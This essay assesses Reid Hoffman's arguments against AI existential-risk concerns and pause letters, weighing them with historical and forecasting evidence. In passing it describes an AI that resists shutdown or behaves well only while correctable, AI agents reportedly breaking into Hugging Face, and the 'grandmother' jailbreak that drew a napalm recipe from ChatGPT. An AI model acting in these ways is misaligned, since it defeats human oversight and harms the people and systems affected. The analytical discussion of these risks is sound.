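# Reid Hoffman's critique of AI existential-risk arguments and "doomers"

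## Who Reid Hoffman is and whom he calls doomers

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded LinkedIn, the professional networking site that Microsoft later bought, and was one of the first funders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. He has written and spoken at length in favour of AI. He argues that fear of an AI catastrophe leads people to bad decisions, and that building AI makes humanity safer on balance. Many people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree with him.

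The disagreement is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Job losses, car crashes and most wars don't count, however bad, because people remain who can rebuild.

Hoffman lists his roles in the introduction to *Superagency*, his January 2025 book with the technology writer Greg Beato. The introduction appears online as Porchlight Books' *The Techo-Humanist Compass*. He supported OpenAI as a donor when it began as a nonprofit lab in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from 2019 to early 2023. In 2022 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. He invests in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock, and he joined Microsoft's board in 2017. Inflection soon changed course. Hoffman told Goldman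 (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that startups in its field could not keep training models at the largest scale, so the people who wanted to continue that work went to Microsoft.

Hoffman's newest company, Manas AI, uses AI to look for cancer drugs. He launched it the week the book came out. In June 2026, in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he said that he would leave Microsoft's board at the end of the year instead of standing again, and that he wanted to spend the time on Manas. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, confirmed in October that Hoffman would leave in December. In the June interview, the interviewer described Hoffman as an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and he did not correct her.

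### The four camps

Hoffman sorts people by what they expect from AI and what they want done about it. He went through the scheme in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, the transcript of a talk he gave at that American foreign-policy institute on 30 January 2025:

- Doomers think AI may destroy humanity and that people should do everything possible to stop it.
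- Gloomers expect AI to arrive regardless, because so many companies and countries are working on it, and to do serious harm short of extinction, such as mass job loss.
- Zoomers want developers to build AI as fast as possible, with few limits.
- Bloomers want fast development with attention to risks. Hoffman counts himself among them.

Doomers and gloomers are often opponents, though they can look like stronger and milder versions of the same pessimism. According to *Superagency*, gloomers think talk of extinction distracts the public from more immediate harms, such as disinformation and biased systems.

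The bloomer position includes a moral claim as well as a forecast. Hoffman's example in the talk was a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average family doctor and costing under five dollars an hour to run. He said that this is within sight, and that those who could have built it sooner are to blame for the suffering that occurs before it arrives. He rejects pauses partly because of the harm he believes delay causes. He also argues that AI should be judged by its net effect on all existential risks combined. In Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he called AI the only way he can think of to deal with a pandemic much worse than COVID-19.

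Hoffman does not oppose all regulation, though his statements about it seem to conflict. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he praised President Biden's executive order on AI. Three days earlier, the Associated Press had published an interview, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025), in which he agreed that it was time to ease up on the Biden administration's regulation of technology. He probably meant that he liked the AI order but disliked the administration's other technology regulation.

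When people object that "doomer" is name-calling, Hoffman replies that doomers use the word for themselves. Some do, often half as a joke, but others who share the worry dislike the label. The larger problem is that his definition ties a belief (AI may destroy humanity) to a policy (stop it). Plenty of people hold the belief without supporting the policy, so an argument against stopping AI doesn't refute the belief. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, an insider's review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be able and inclined to take over the world. They agree much less on whether extinction would follow. The review adds that the more mainstream safety organisations regard the book's demand for a halt as unworkable and as a rejection of useful work.

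### The doomer case as Hoffman states it

At the Council on Foreign Relations, the host asked Hoffman to argue the doomer side as if he were back in a school debating club. In that role, he said that machines will become much smarter than people, and that either hostile humans will then direct them against other humans, or the machines will see no use for the "semi-stupid monkeys" in their way and go off and do their own thing. In support, he said that computers run much faster than brains, so a thinking machine could far surpass people, and that humans, as the cleverest species so far, have reordered the world to suit themselves.

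He added that it is not clear anyone will get to superintelligence. This seems to conflict with the Liedtke interview from the same week, in which he said that some version of it already exists. He seems to use the word both for systems that beat people at particular tasks and for a system that beats them at everything, and only the second sense matters to the doomers' argument.

For an answer given on the spot, it is a fair sketch of what doomers fear. It says little about why they think it likely. Compare the outline on The Deep Dish, a personal blog whose author has since become much less worried. It runs in four steps:

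1. An AI that can do anything a human can may be only months or years away.
2. Human intelligence is not the upper limit.
3. A human-level system could quickly improve itself into a superintelligence.
4. Nobody has a certain way to align such a system's goals with human survival.

Hoffman covers the second step and touches on the third. The fourth is missing, and safety researchers put most of their weight there.

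Their reasoning starts from how developers make these systems. Developers take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, score its output, and have an algorithm repeatedly shift the numbers towards whatever scored better, so nobody writes the AI's aims into it directly. The resulting system behaves well on the tests, but several different aims can produce the same good behaviour. A system that pursues what its users need and one that pursues high scores will act alike as long as the two coincide, but they will act differently in some situation that training never covered. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to look inside the network and establish which aim it has.

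The blog calls its fourth step the orthogonality thesis, but strictly that name belongs to a narrower claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's claim matters here because it implies that high intelligence alone would not make a machine kind.

The argument also does not require a machine that despises anyone. Nearly every aim is easier to reach with more computers, more money and no risk of being switched off. A system with a dull aim, such as finishing a very long calculation, would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and people could be harmed as a side effect, as frogs are when a farmer drains a marsh. Hoffman's remark about humans reordering the world is close to this argument. His "monkeys" line instead suggests contempt, as does the Terminator, the killer robot from the films, which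 is his usual shorthand for the whole position.

Hoffman does know the missing step, since the introduction from Porchlight Books mentions researchers who expect AI to act with full autonomy in ways that do not match human values or intentions. It then turns to HAL, the Borg and the Terminator, and asks whether these are the right stories to tell. To answer the researchers and not just the science fiction, he would have to explain how developers can find out what a system is aiming at, or why it would not matter if they could not.

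### Superagency and iterative deployment

Hoffman thinks most fears about AI, from lost jobs to lost privacy to killer robots, are fears about losing agency, a person's ability to make choices and influence their own life. He expects agency to grow instead. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato use the title word for what happens when millions of people get the same breakthrough technology at once, so that each gains from everyone else's new abilities as well as their own. The standard example is the car. It lets its owner travel further, and it also lets a doctor drive to a sick grandparent who cannot be moved, so the grandparent benefits without owning a car.

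To steer towards that result, Hoffman proposes a "techno-humanist compass" rather than a blueprint. He argues that nobody can plan the future of AI in detail, but people can keep asking whether each step widens or narrows human agency, and correct their course as they go. In practice this means iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a technology in steps, watching what goes wrong and fixing it.

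Hoffman again uses cars as his model. Urban Lehner, reviewing the book in Asia Times, retells its account of how early motorists broke wrists, arms and jaws on hand cranks until the electric starter was invented in 1911. Cadillac offered it the next year because it helped sell cars, and it later became standard without regulators having to ask. With seat belts, as Hoffman told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations, the industry pushed back and the public authorities insisted, rightly in his view. He counts this as iterative deployment too, because the rule responded to harm people had seen on the roads rather than harm somebody had imagined beforehand.

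He would regulate AI in a similar way. Governments should name the harm they want to prevent, decide how to measure it, and have auditors check the companies. In his example, a social media platform would pay little or nothing if terrorist footage were shown once, a fee if it reached 10,000 people, and a larger fee if it reached 100,000. The company would work out for itself how to avoid the fees.

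This approach is attractive for ordinary harms because it gives companies a reason to solve the problem and spares lawmakers from guessing at the solution. It also assumes that the damage is small enough to survive and visible enough to count, as it is with cars and video clips. People died in cars before the survivors made seat belts compulsory, but an existential catastrophe would by definition leave nobody to change the rules. Iterative deployment could still help if smaller warnings came before a catastrophe, and Hoffman's method depends on this. Lehner, who liked the book, ended on nearly the same doubt. He wrote that Hoffman and Beato never say how serious the "Terminator scenario" is, and he wondered whether innovation alone could contain it.

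### The argument from past technologies

Hoffman bases his confidence in learning as we go on a historical argument. In the Porchlight Books extract, he recalls that fifteenth-century critics expected the printing press to spread heresy and misinformation and to weaken the clergy. Critics of the telephone thought it would replace visits and make friends too transparent to each other. Critics of the car thought it would ruin the family, because bachelors would save for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* reported that labour experts feared a growing class of the "permanently unemployed", and Hoffman notes that American unemployment is now lower than it was that year. Each technology became a normal part of life, and most people would say it left them freer.

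The pattern is real and should make anyone cautious about predicting social collapse, but the record is less tidy than the list. The printing press did spread heresy and weaken the clergy. Hoffman himself says that nearly a century of religious war followed, and that bad transitions of this kind are the risk that worries him most. The list also consists of technologies that turned out well, and omits harmful ones such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

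Hoffman reports a further reply from critics of the argument, that this time the technology itself is different. A printing press does nothing until somebody works it, whereas AI systems increasingly choose their own steps towards a goal. Hoffman grants that this matters. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he told an audience at the Wharton business school that AI particularly frightens people because "it's an agent". In the book's introduction he asks what will become of human agency if such systems can replace people entirely, and whether that is a reason to slow down. He answers that people should take part in shaping the technology with an urgency that matches its speed, but this advice does not show that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI.

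Hoffman's historical examples are also weak statistical evidence that a technology is safe. A summary of the book lists seven: writing, the printing press, the steam engine, mechanical spinning and weaving, the telephone, the car and the computer. Even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, which is absurdly high, the chance of surviving all seven would have been about 48 per cent (0.9 to the seventh power). At one in a hundred, it would have been 93 per cent. Surviving all seven is therefore very weak evidence about whether the risk was zero or just fairly small, and even a one-in-a-hundred risk of killing everyone would be enormous. People can also only look back on a history in which humanity survived, so they would see a clean record whatever the odds had been. The mistaken predictions in Hoffman's examples were about marriage and jobs, and nobody in those examples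 was predicting extinction.

When Liedtke asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who regards AI as a threat to humanity, Hoffman talked about everyday risk rather than using the historical argument. He said he compares risks with that of driving to the airport, and does not worry much about anything on that level. If someone tells him the risk is existential, he answers that this is a reason to put more effort into protection and steering. Most safety researchers would accept that answer, but the driving comparison does not fit existential risk, since a car trip endangers one life or a few, not humanity's survival.

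### The charge of self-interest

Hoffman has money and reputation invested in the industry he defends. In the introduction published by Porchlight Books, he acknowledges that some will see his optimism as hype and his many roles as a constant incentive to overstate AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He argues the opposite, saying that he is involved because he believes AI can do great good, that he has watched its progress first-hand, and that he stays alert to the dangers because he wants the technology to succeed.

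In Hoffman's favor, a spokesperson told Goldman that his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm belongs to his nonprofit foundation and that any gains will go to his philanthropic work. But he still has other interests, and leaving Microsoft's board ends only one of his roles.

Reviewers have pressed the point too, relying more on the book's text than on Hoffman's finances. Kirkus Reviews' *Superagency* calls the book's proposals "industry-friendly" and its comparisons oversimplified, citing a passage that likens rules for language models to laws against robbery. It does not mention his investments. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are ruder. On their podcast, in *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'* (2025), they present the book as a venture capitalist's "magical thinking". Both specialize in challenging exaggerated claims about AI, and neither is a doomer. In Hoffman's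 scheme they would be closest to the gloomers.

His answer shows that he could be sincere, and there is no good reason to doubt his sincerity. But it is weak evidence that he is unbiased, because people with a stake in a question usually believe what they say about it. Hoffman makes this point himself a few pages earlier, writing that every group is "generally adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good".

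Hoffman's appeal to first-hand knowledge is even weaker. At the Council on Foreign Relations he took it further, saying that only people from the industry really understand AI at scale, and that academics who are frightened by the scale do not understand how it works. But he acknowledges in his own introduction that some AI developers also think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They have seen the same progress as closely as he has, and some of them have stakes in the same companies.

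## The open letters asking for a pause, and why Hoffman rejects them

Since 2023, AI researchers and public figures have signed three prominent letters about slowing AI development. Hoffman has rejected two of them, both mainly because he thinks only the careful developers would stop. The signers asked for quite different things, though, and his objection is stronger against some of their requests than others.

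### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known letter in March 2023. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed. According to Business Insider, Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI developer Stability AI, also signed.

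At a London festival that September, Hoffman called the idea "foolish" and a blanket six-month pause "anti-humanist" (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*). He mocked the belief that a letter could make every human being stop. He added that if people had refused to drive until cars had seat belts and crumple zones, his audience would have arrived by horse and carriage. That comparison exaggerates the request, which was to pause for six months, not until AI was safe.

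It fits the institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 better. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The proposed prohibition had no end date, but it applied only to superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates among the signers, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Another signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, though the statement itself uses the word "prohibition".

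A few weeks later, Hoffman spoke on his podcast *Possible* with Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. When Hoffman's co-host, Aria Finger, brought up "another AI pause letter", almost certainly the October statement, Hoffman said that pause letters are "frankly dumb". The transcript appears as the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*.

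Employees of the AI companies themselves signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems work on building better AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers. They are a small minority of the workforce (by an early tally, about 10 per cent at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google), but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

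It is unclear whether Hoffman has responded to *Pacing the Frontier*. His closest known statement is a December 2026 remark that slowing down does not help people predict the future.

### The selection argument

Hoffman's main objection concerns who would obey. He gave it to Raskin in roughly these steps:

1. People divide into groups and compete, and the groups disagree about what AI will do.
2. A letter can only persuade, and it persuades the developers who already worry about the effect on humanity.
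3. Those developers slow down while the others carry on.
4. The others take the lead, so the people who care least about safety end up designing the most advanced AI.

He had called this a "simple syllogism" two years earlier, in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. He means partly that China would carry on, but he also told Raskin that there are rival groups within American technology.

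To check the argument with invented numbers, suppose five developers all advance at the same speed. A leads, B is one month behind, and both would obey a request to pause. C is four months behind A, D is six and E is nine, and none of them would obey. The table shows how many months behind the leader each developer is, today and after a six-month pause.

| Developer | Today | If only A and B pause | If all five pause |
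|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 9 | 5 | 9 |

If only A and B pause for six months, C takes the lead, as Hoffman predicts. But a three-month pause would have left A one month ahead, so careful developers can give up part of a lead without losing it. Even the six-month pause slows the field as a whole. Without it, A would have moved six months beyond today's best system, whereas C gets only two months beyond. The world therefore gains four months, but the new leader is less careful. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more careful A is than C, and on what people do with the extra time.

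The assumption of equal speed probably favours Hoffman's argument as well. Trailing developers learn from leading ones, partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If A and B stopped releasing models, C would have less to copy.

If the pause binds all five and inspectors can verify it, their order stays the same and each has six months for safety work. Even if E trained in secret throughout, it would still finish three months behind A. If C cheated, it would take the lead, so inspectors would need to watch the closest rivals hardest. The selection argument therefore counts against voluntary pauses, but the 2023 letter called for a verifiable one, with governments stepping in if needed.

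Hoffman can still reply that no such agreement will happen. He told Raskin it was an illusion to expect even 80 or 90 per cent of developers to slow down together. Supporters do have mechanisms in mind, and a later Clearer Thinking episode discusses chip tracking, training thresholds, inspections and a deal between the United States and China. But their precedents are weak. Raskin's colleague Tristan Harris points to an understanding between Presidents Xi and Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but neither side had to give up much for that, and a country could lose a great deal by giving up ground in AI.

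Hoffman accepts binding rules elsewhere. In the conversation with Raskin, he called child labour laws the principal limitation on capitalism, and those laws solved a similar selection problem. A factory owner who refused to hire children would have lost business to owners who hired them, so appeals to conscience would have rewarded the worst employers. A law that applied to every owner fixed this. AI is harder to regulate this way because a national law does not reach developers abroad.

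Greenberg challenged the other premise, that the leading developers are the careful ones, by saying that the people most worried about AI aren't building it. Hoffman answered that many of the loudest worriers are building it, some with "messiah complexes", and that he prefers developers who consult other people. Greenberg also asked whether the two of them just accepted different levels of risk, since nobody would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Hoffman replied that somebody will always find 10 per cent acceptable and build AI anyway, so safety-minded developers should build it first and set the standards.

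Developing AI first only helps if other developers then adopt the leader's safety standards. Developers who would ignore a request to pause may also ignore a request to copy expensive safeguards. Hoffman's plan works best where safety features also attract buyers, as the electric starter did in cars. Otherwise, it needs the same kind of enforcement as a pause.

### The case for the later letters

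*Pacing the Frontier* starts from Hoffman's own premise that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It concludes that governments should build the means for everyone to slow down together. Many of its signers are also people he wanted to lead AI development. In 2023 he told Greenberg to support the safety-minded groups at the leading labs, and three years later senior figures at those labs asked for help with the problem he had described.

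Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, has defended both of the later letters, though not in response to Hoffman. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be glad about the 2023 letter, which he thought was flawed and did not sign. He writes that opponents used it for years afterwards to claim that anyone worried about AI must want an immediate pause. The discussion on *Possible* is arguably an example, because Finger presented the October statement as a pause letter and Hoffman answered with an argument about pauses.

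Mowshowitz reads the statement as applying only to projects that could plausibly produce a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years off should expect little disruption in the meantime, and Hoffman has said it isn't clear that anyone will build it. The policy analyst Dean Ball had a better objection than Hoffman's. He could not see how existing research would proceed if developers had to wait for proof of safety, and he feared the power of any global body strong enough to enforce the rule.

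Ball, who was working at OpenAI by July 2026, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Mowshowitz defends the letter on the same ground in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Until that month, Mowshowitz had opposed forcing labs to slow down because the tools were poor and it was too early. He wanted governments to prepare because negotiating and building monitoring systems take time. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, criticised the letter from the other side, arguing that engineers who disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once.

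Geoffrey Irving, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, goes further and denies that labs need an agreement before they stop. He argues that the danger is now so great that stopping alone is rational, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the next. There is a little evidence that a leading lab can stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its model training after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. But he was reacting to OpenAI's own security failure, and he still meant to release its next model soon. Shortly afterwards, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still racing ahead.

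### Whether waiting teaches anything

In January 2024, the writer Robert Wright asked Hoffman whether people can slow AI down and whether they should, according to the interview's topic list (Nonzero, 2024). The selection argument mostly concerns whether they can. Hoffman also thinks they shouldn't, partly because delay would harm people and partly because he doubts that waiting makes anyone wiser. He told a San Francisco conference, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

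Hoffman had made the positive half of this argument to Greenberg in 2023. Greenberg asked whether pausing releases while research continued would avoid the selection problem. (The signers had asked for a pause in training.) Hoffman said research and release are hard to separate because developers find the real problems only by releasing systems, which is why he favours iterative deployment.

Their example was a trick users played on ChatGPT. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm but supplied one when a user asked it to play a grandmother who used to read such recipes at bedtime. Developers might never have thought of this trick in a laboratory, but once they had seen it, they could train the model to refuse.

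Hoffman is right that time alone teaches very little, but most supporters of a slowdown want to use the time for work and don't aim for perfect prediction. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, would use it for better tools for looking inside models, experienced outside auditors and stronger means of control. Some of that work requires studying advanced models, so the timing of a pause matters. One man who came to support the letter's cause concedes that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He thinks six months might be decisive now that AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster.

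Hoffman told Greenberg that human-level AI lay behind a "fog", but poor foresight can also be a reason to go slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the important thresholds may not be obvious, and that a lab could cross one without noticing. He was arguing for much more than a six-month pause, but his point about thresholds does not depend on that remedy.

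It also strengthens the main objection to iterative deployment, that people can learn only from failures they notice and survive. The napalm trick was easy to spot, the recipe was already on the internet, and OpenAI could retrain the model afterwards. But if a system behaved well only while people could correct it, its early record would look excellent, and its first informative failure would come when they no longer could. A Google DeepMind signer of *Pacing the Frontier* likewise says in Mowshowitz's collection of comments that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

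Hoffman's method depends on smaller warnings, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But it also includes correcting what went wrong, and Altman started with a pause when he did that after the break-in.

Hoffman had said that larger models seem easier to align, and rated the evidence as a little better than a hypothesis and a little worse than a proof. Greenberg replied that each failure also becomes more dangerous as models improve. A weak model repeats a bomb recipe, a better one helps find the ingredients, and one with access to online accounts orders them and hides the trail. If both trends are real, the total danger depends on which is faster. Hoffman called this a great point and said his main worry was bad actors using AI.

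He also made an exception for AI that improves itself. Asked about human-level AI in 2023, he said that developers should approach self-improving systems very carefully, "if at all, maybe never". Automated AI research is the most likely route to such a system, and the 2026 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want the power to slow it. He therefore has good reason to support their request, unless he has changed his mind or thinks the tools for slowing the research would themselves do harm.

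### Raskin on the race, and what the two agreed on

When Finger asked Raskin whether he supported the pause, Raskin said that a yes or no answer would leave out too much, and that he wanted people to develop AI differently. He objected to the race, arguing that companies hoping to own the world economy have the strongest possible incentive to cut corners on safety. He said the countries racing China imagine that they will get a weapon they can control, though nobody has yet shown that such control is possible.

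This directly challenges Hoffman's plan of keeping careful people in front, because it suggests they may not stay careful. Raskin spoke from experience, having invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user moves down the page, before social media companies used it to hold people's attention. He concluded that "incentives eat intentions". Hoffman did not dispute this, but added that it happens at scale and over time. Since the leading AI companies now operate at enormous scale, that qualification makes the problem look worse for them.

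Raskin also cited a Stanford paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, in which AI systems competed for engagement on social media. As he remembered the figures, an 8 per cent gain in engagement came with 188 per cent more disinformation, although the researchers had told the systems not to lie. The experiment tested AI systems, not the companies that build them, so it supports his view of the companies only by analogy.

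He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the industrial revolution, which brought child labour and lead poisoning along with its benefits, and said the same performance with AI would earn an F. Hoffman agreed that people need a much better grade and said AI could help them get it. He also agreed that developers should improve their control over AI systems, though he thinks complete control is a "chimera".

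Hoffman and Raskin agreed most firmly about disclosure. Hoffman had guessed that chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause. Raskin replied that only the companies could know, and that they have no incentive to look because anything they found would create legal liability. (He mentioned that his side had provided expert witnesses in suicide cases against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.ai.) Hoffman said they "1000% agree" on this point. He wanted the government to ask the major technology companies a set of questions and require audited answers, some public and some confidential. Raskin also wanted outside researchers to have access, and he did not want the companies to frame the questions.

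Compulsory disclosure would also help with a pause, since nobody can verify one without knowing what developers are training. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wants to begin with more openness about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. Hoffman and Raskin were talking about harm to users, so they would have to add questions about training to their list. But Hoffman already wants auditors with the legal power to demand answers from every large developer, which is a good part of what a verified pause would need.

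## Hoffman's claim that building AI lowers the total risk to humanity

Hoffman does not think AI has to be perfectly safe to be worth building. He thinks it only has to remove more danger than it adds. He set out this net-risk argument in a spring 2025 interview, and a reader's condensed notes on it, *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, give roughly these steps:

1. If killer robots were the only threat to humanity, they would be a serious problem.
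2. But pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and asteroids already threaten humanity.
3. AI adds some chance of a superintelligent machine going out of control. It may also make biological weapons easier to build, though people can already build them without it.
4. AI could help to track and stop pandemics, fight climate change, and find and deal with dangerous asteroids.
5. So even without perfect control, AI improves humanity's chances, and by a lot.

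Others had argued this before Hoffman. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, written in reply to the March 2023 pause letter, lists similar dangers and argues that not pursuing advanced AI is the greater existential risk.

The principle is sensible, since nobody should judge a medicine by its side effects alone. Hoffman had already applied it to cars. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports him saying that society would be worse off today if it had weighed only crashes and injuries. But whether AI lowers the total risk depends on how much risk it adds and how much it removes, and the notes on his interview contain no figures.

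### The argument as a condition

Call the existential risk that AI adds p. Call each of the other risks r, and let c be the share of that risk that AI removes. Building AI lowers the total when

p < c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + …

with one term for each other risk. (This is an approximation that works while the risks are small.) Suppose humanity faced a 2 per cent risk from pandemics and a 1 per cent risk from nuclear war, and AI halved the first and left the second alone. AI could then add up to 1 percentage point of its own before the total rose.

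AI can remove at most 100 per cent of each other risk, so it cannot lower the total if its own risk is larger than all the others combined. The share it removes can also be negative, if AI makes one of the other dangers worse.

### Putting in published estimates

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the odds of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at roughly 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets.

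In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants separately estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and of a lesser catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

In the table, the other dangers are those on Hoffman's list for Ord, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics for the tournament. The tournament figures are group medians.

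| Estimate | Risk from AI | Other dangers combined | Share of them AI must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.5% | more than all |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.08% | more than all |
| Specialists, extinction | 3% | 1.6% | more than all |
| Superforecasters, lesser catastrophe | 2.1% | 4.8% | 44% |
| Specialists, lesser catastrophe | 12% | 11% | about all |

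Hoffman's argument fails for extinction under every set of estimates. Specialists put the risk from AI eight times as high as superforecasters do, but both groups put it well above the combined risk from nuclear war and engineered plagues. By their estimates, humanity would be more likely to die out with AI than without it, even if AI eliminated both of those dangers. Ord's estimates for every danger except AI, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 9 per cent, which is still less than his 10 per cent for AI.

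There is much more risk for AI to remove in the case of the lesser catastrophe, because a nuclear war could kill a billion people without coming close to killing everyone. By the superforecasters' figures, AI would only have to remove a little under half of that risk for Hoffman's claim to hold. His claim is therefore more plausible for disasters that humanity would survive than for the existential risks he was talking about.

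These figures are uncertain. Ord says each of his could easily be three times too high or too low, and if AI's were too high and engineered pandemics' too low, Hoffman could be right. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT came out, and its forecasters underrated what AI could do. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year. This is a reason not to rely heavily on their 0.38 per cent estimate, although forecasters can underrate AI's abilities without underrating its danger.

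The condition depends on how large the other risks would be in a world without AI, but the forecasters were predicting the actual world, where they expected people to build AI. Their figures for pandemics and war therefore already include some of AI's help and some of its harm. If AI helps a lot, those risks would be larger without it than the table shows, which favours Hoffman.

Newer opinions are even further apart. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. That is about thirty times the combined ten-year risk from Ord's other dangers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks such scenarios are fantasies, and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*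 (Marcus, 2026) he tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. If Marcus is right and the risk stays close to zero, the net-risk argument succeeds easily, but Hoffman hardly needs it because there would be little danger to outweigh.

### Whether AI reduces the other risks

Asteroids add almost nothing to the total risk. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* points out that people can estimate natural threats fairly accurately from history, which suggests they are small. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. Even without advanced AI, astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

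Hoffman makes a more detailed case on climate change. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that AI companies are ordering billions of dollars' worth of geothermal and nuclear power, which helps those industries grow, and that a DeepMind system cut energy use in Google's already efficient data centres by 15 per cent. He also hoped that AI might make fusion work. But Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, so even a complete solution would lower the total risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Solving climate change would do far more good by preventing ordinary suffering.

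Hoffman lists nuclear war as a danger but, at least in the notes, not as one AI would help with. This omission matters because nuclear war makes up most of the superforecasters' figure for lesser catastrophes. Even if AI eliminated engineered pandemics, it would still have to remove a third of the nuclear risk to offset the risk AI itself adds. Perhaps AI could help diplomats or verify treaties, but it could also help one side find the other's missile submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting.

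The remaining risk on Hoffman's list is pandemics. Engineered pandemics account for more than nine-tenths of the risk that Ord assigns to the whole list. Hoffman accepts that AI may make biological weapons easier to build, but says AI is also the only real defence he can see. *Reid Hoffman*, a profile that the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI compiles with AI assistance, reports that in 2026 he called existential risk from AI "way overblown" and still saw AI as part of the solution in biosecurity and cybersecurity.

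AI could help to spot an outbreak or design a vaccine. But a defence against weapons that AI made easier to build just cancels harm that AI caused. To lower the total risk, AI must also reduce the danger that existed before. The word "only" is also too strong, because some defences don't require more powerful AI. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile good masks and improve the air in buildings.

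### How likely Hoffman thinks the danger is

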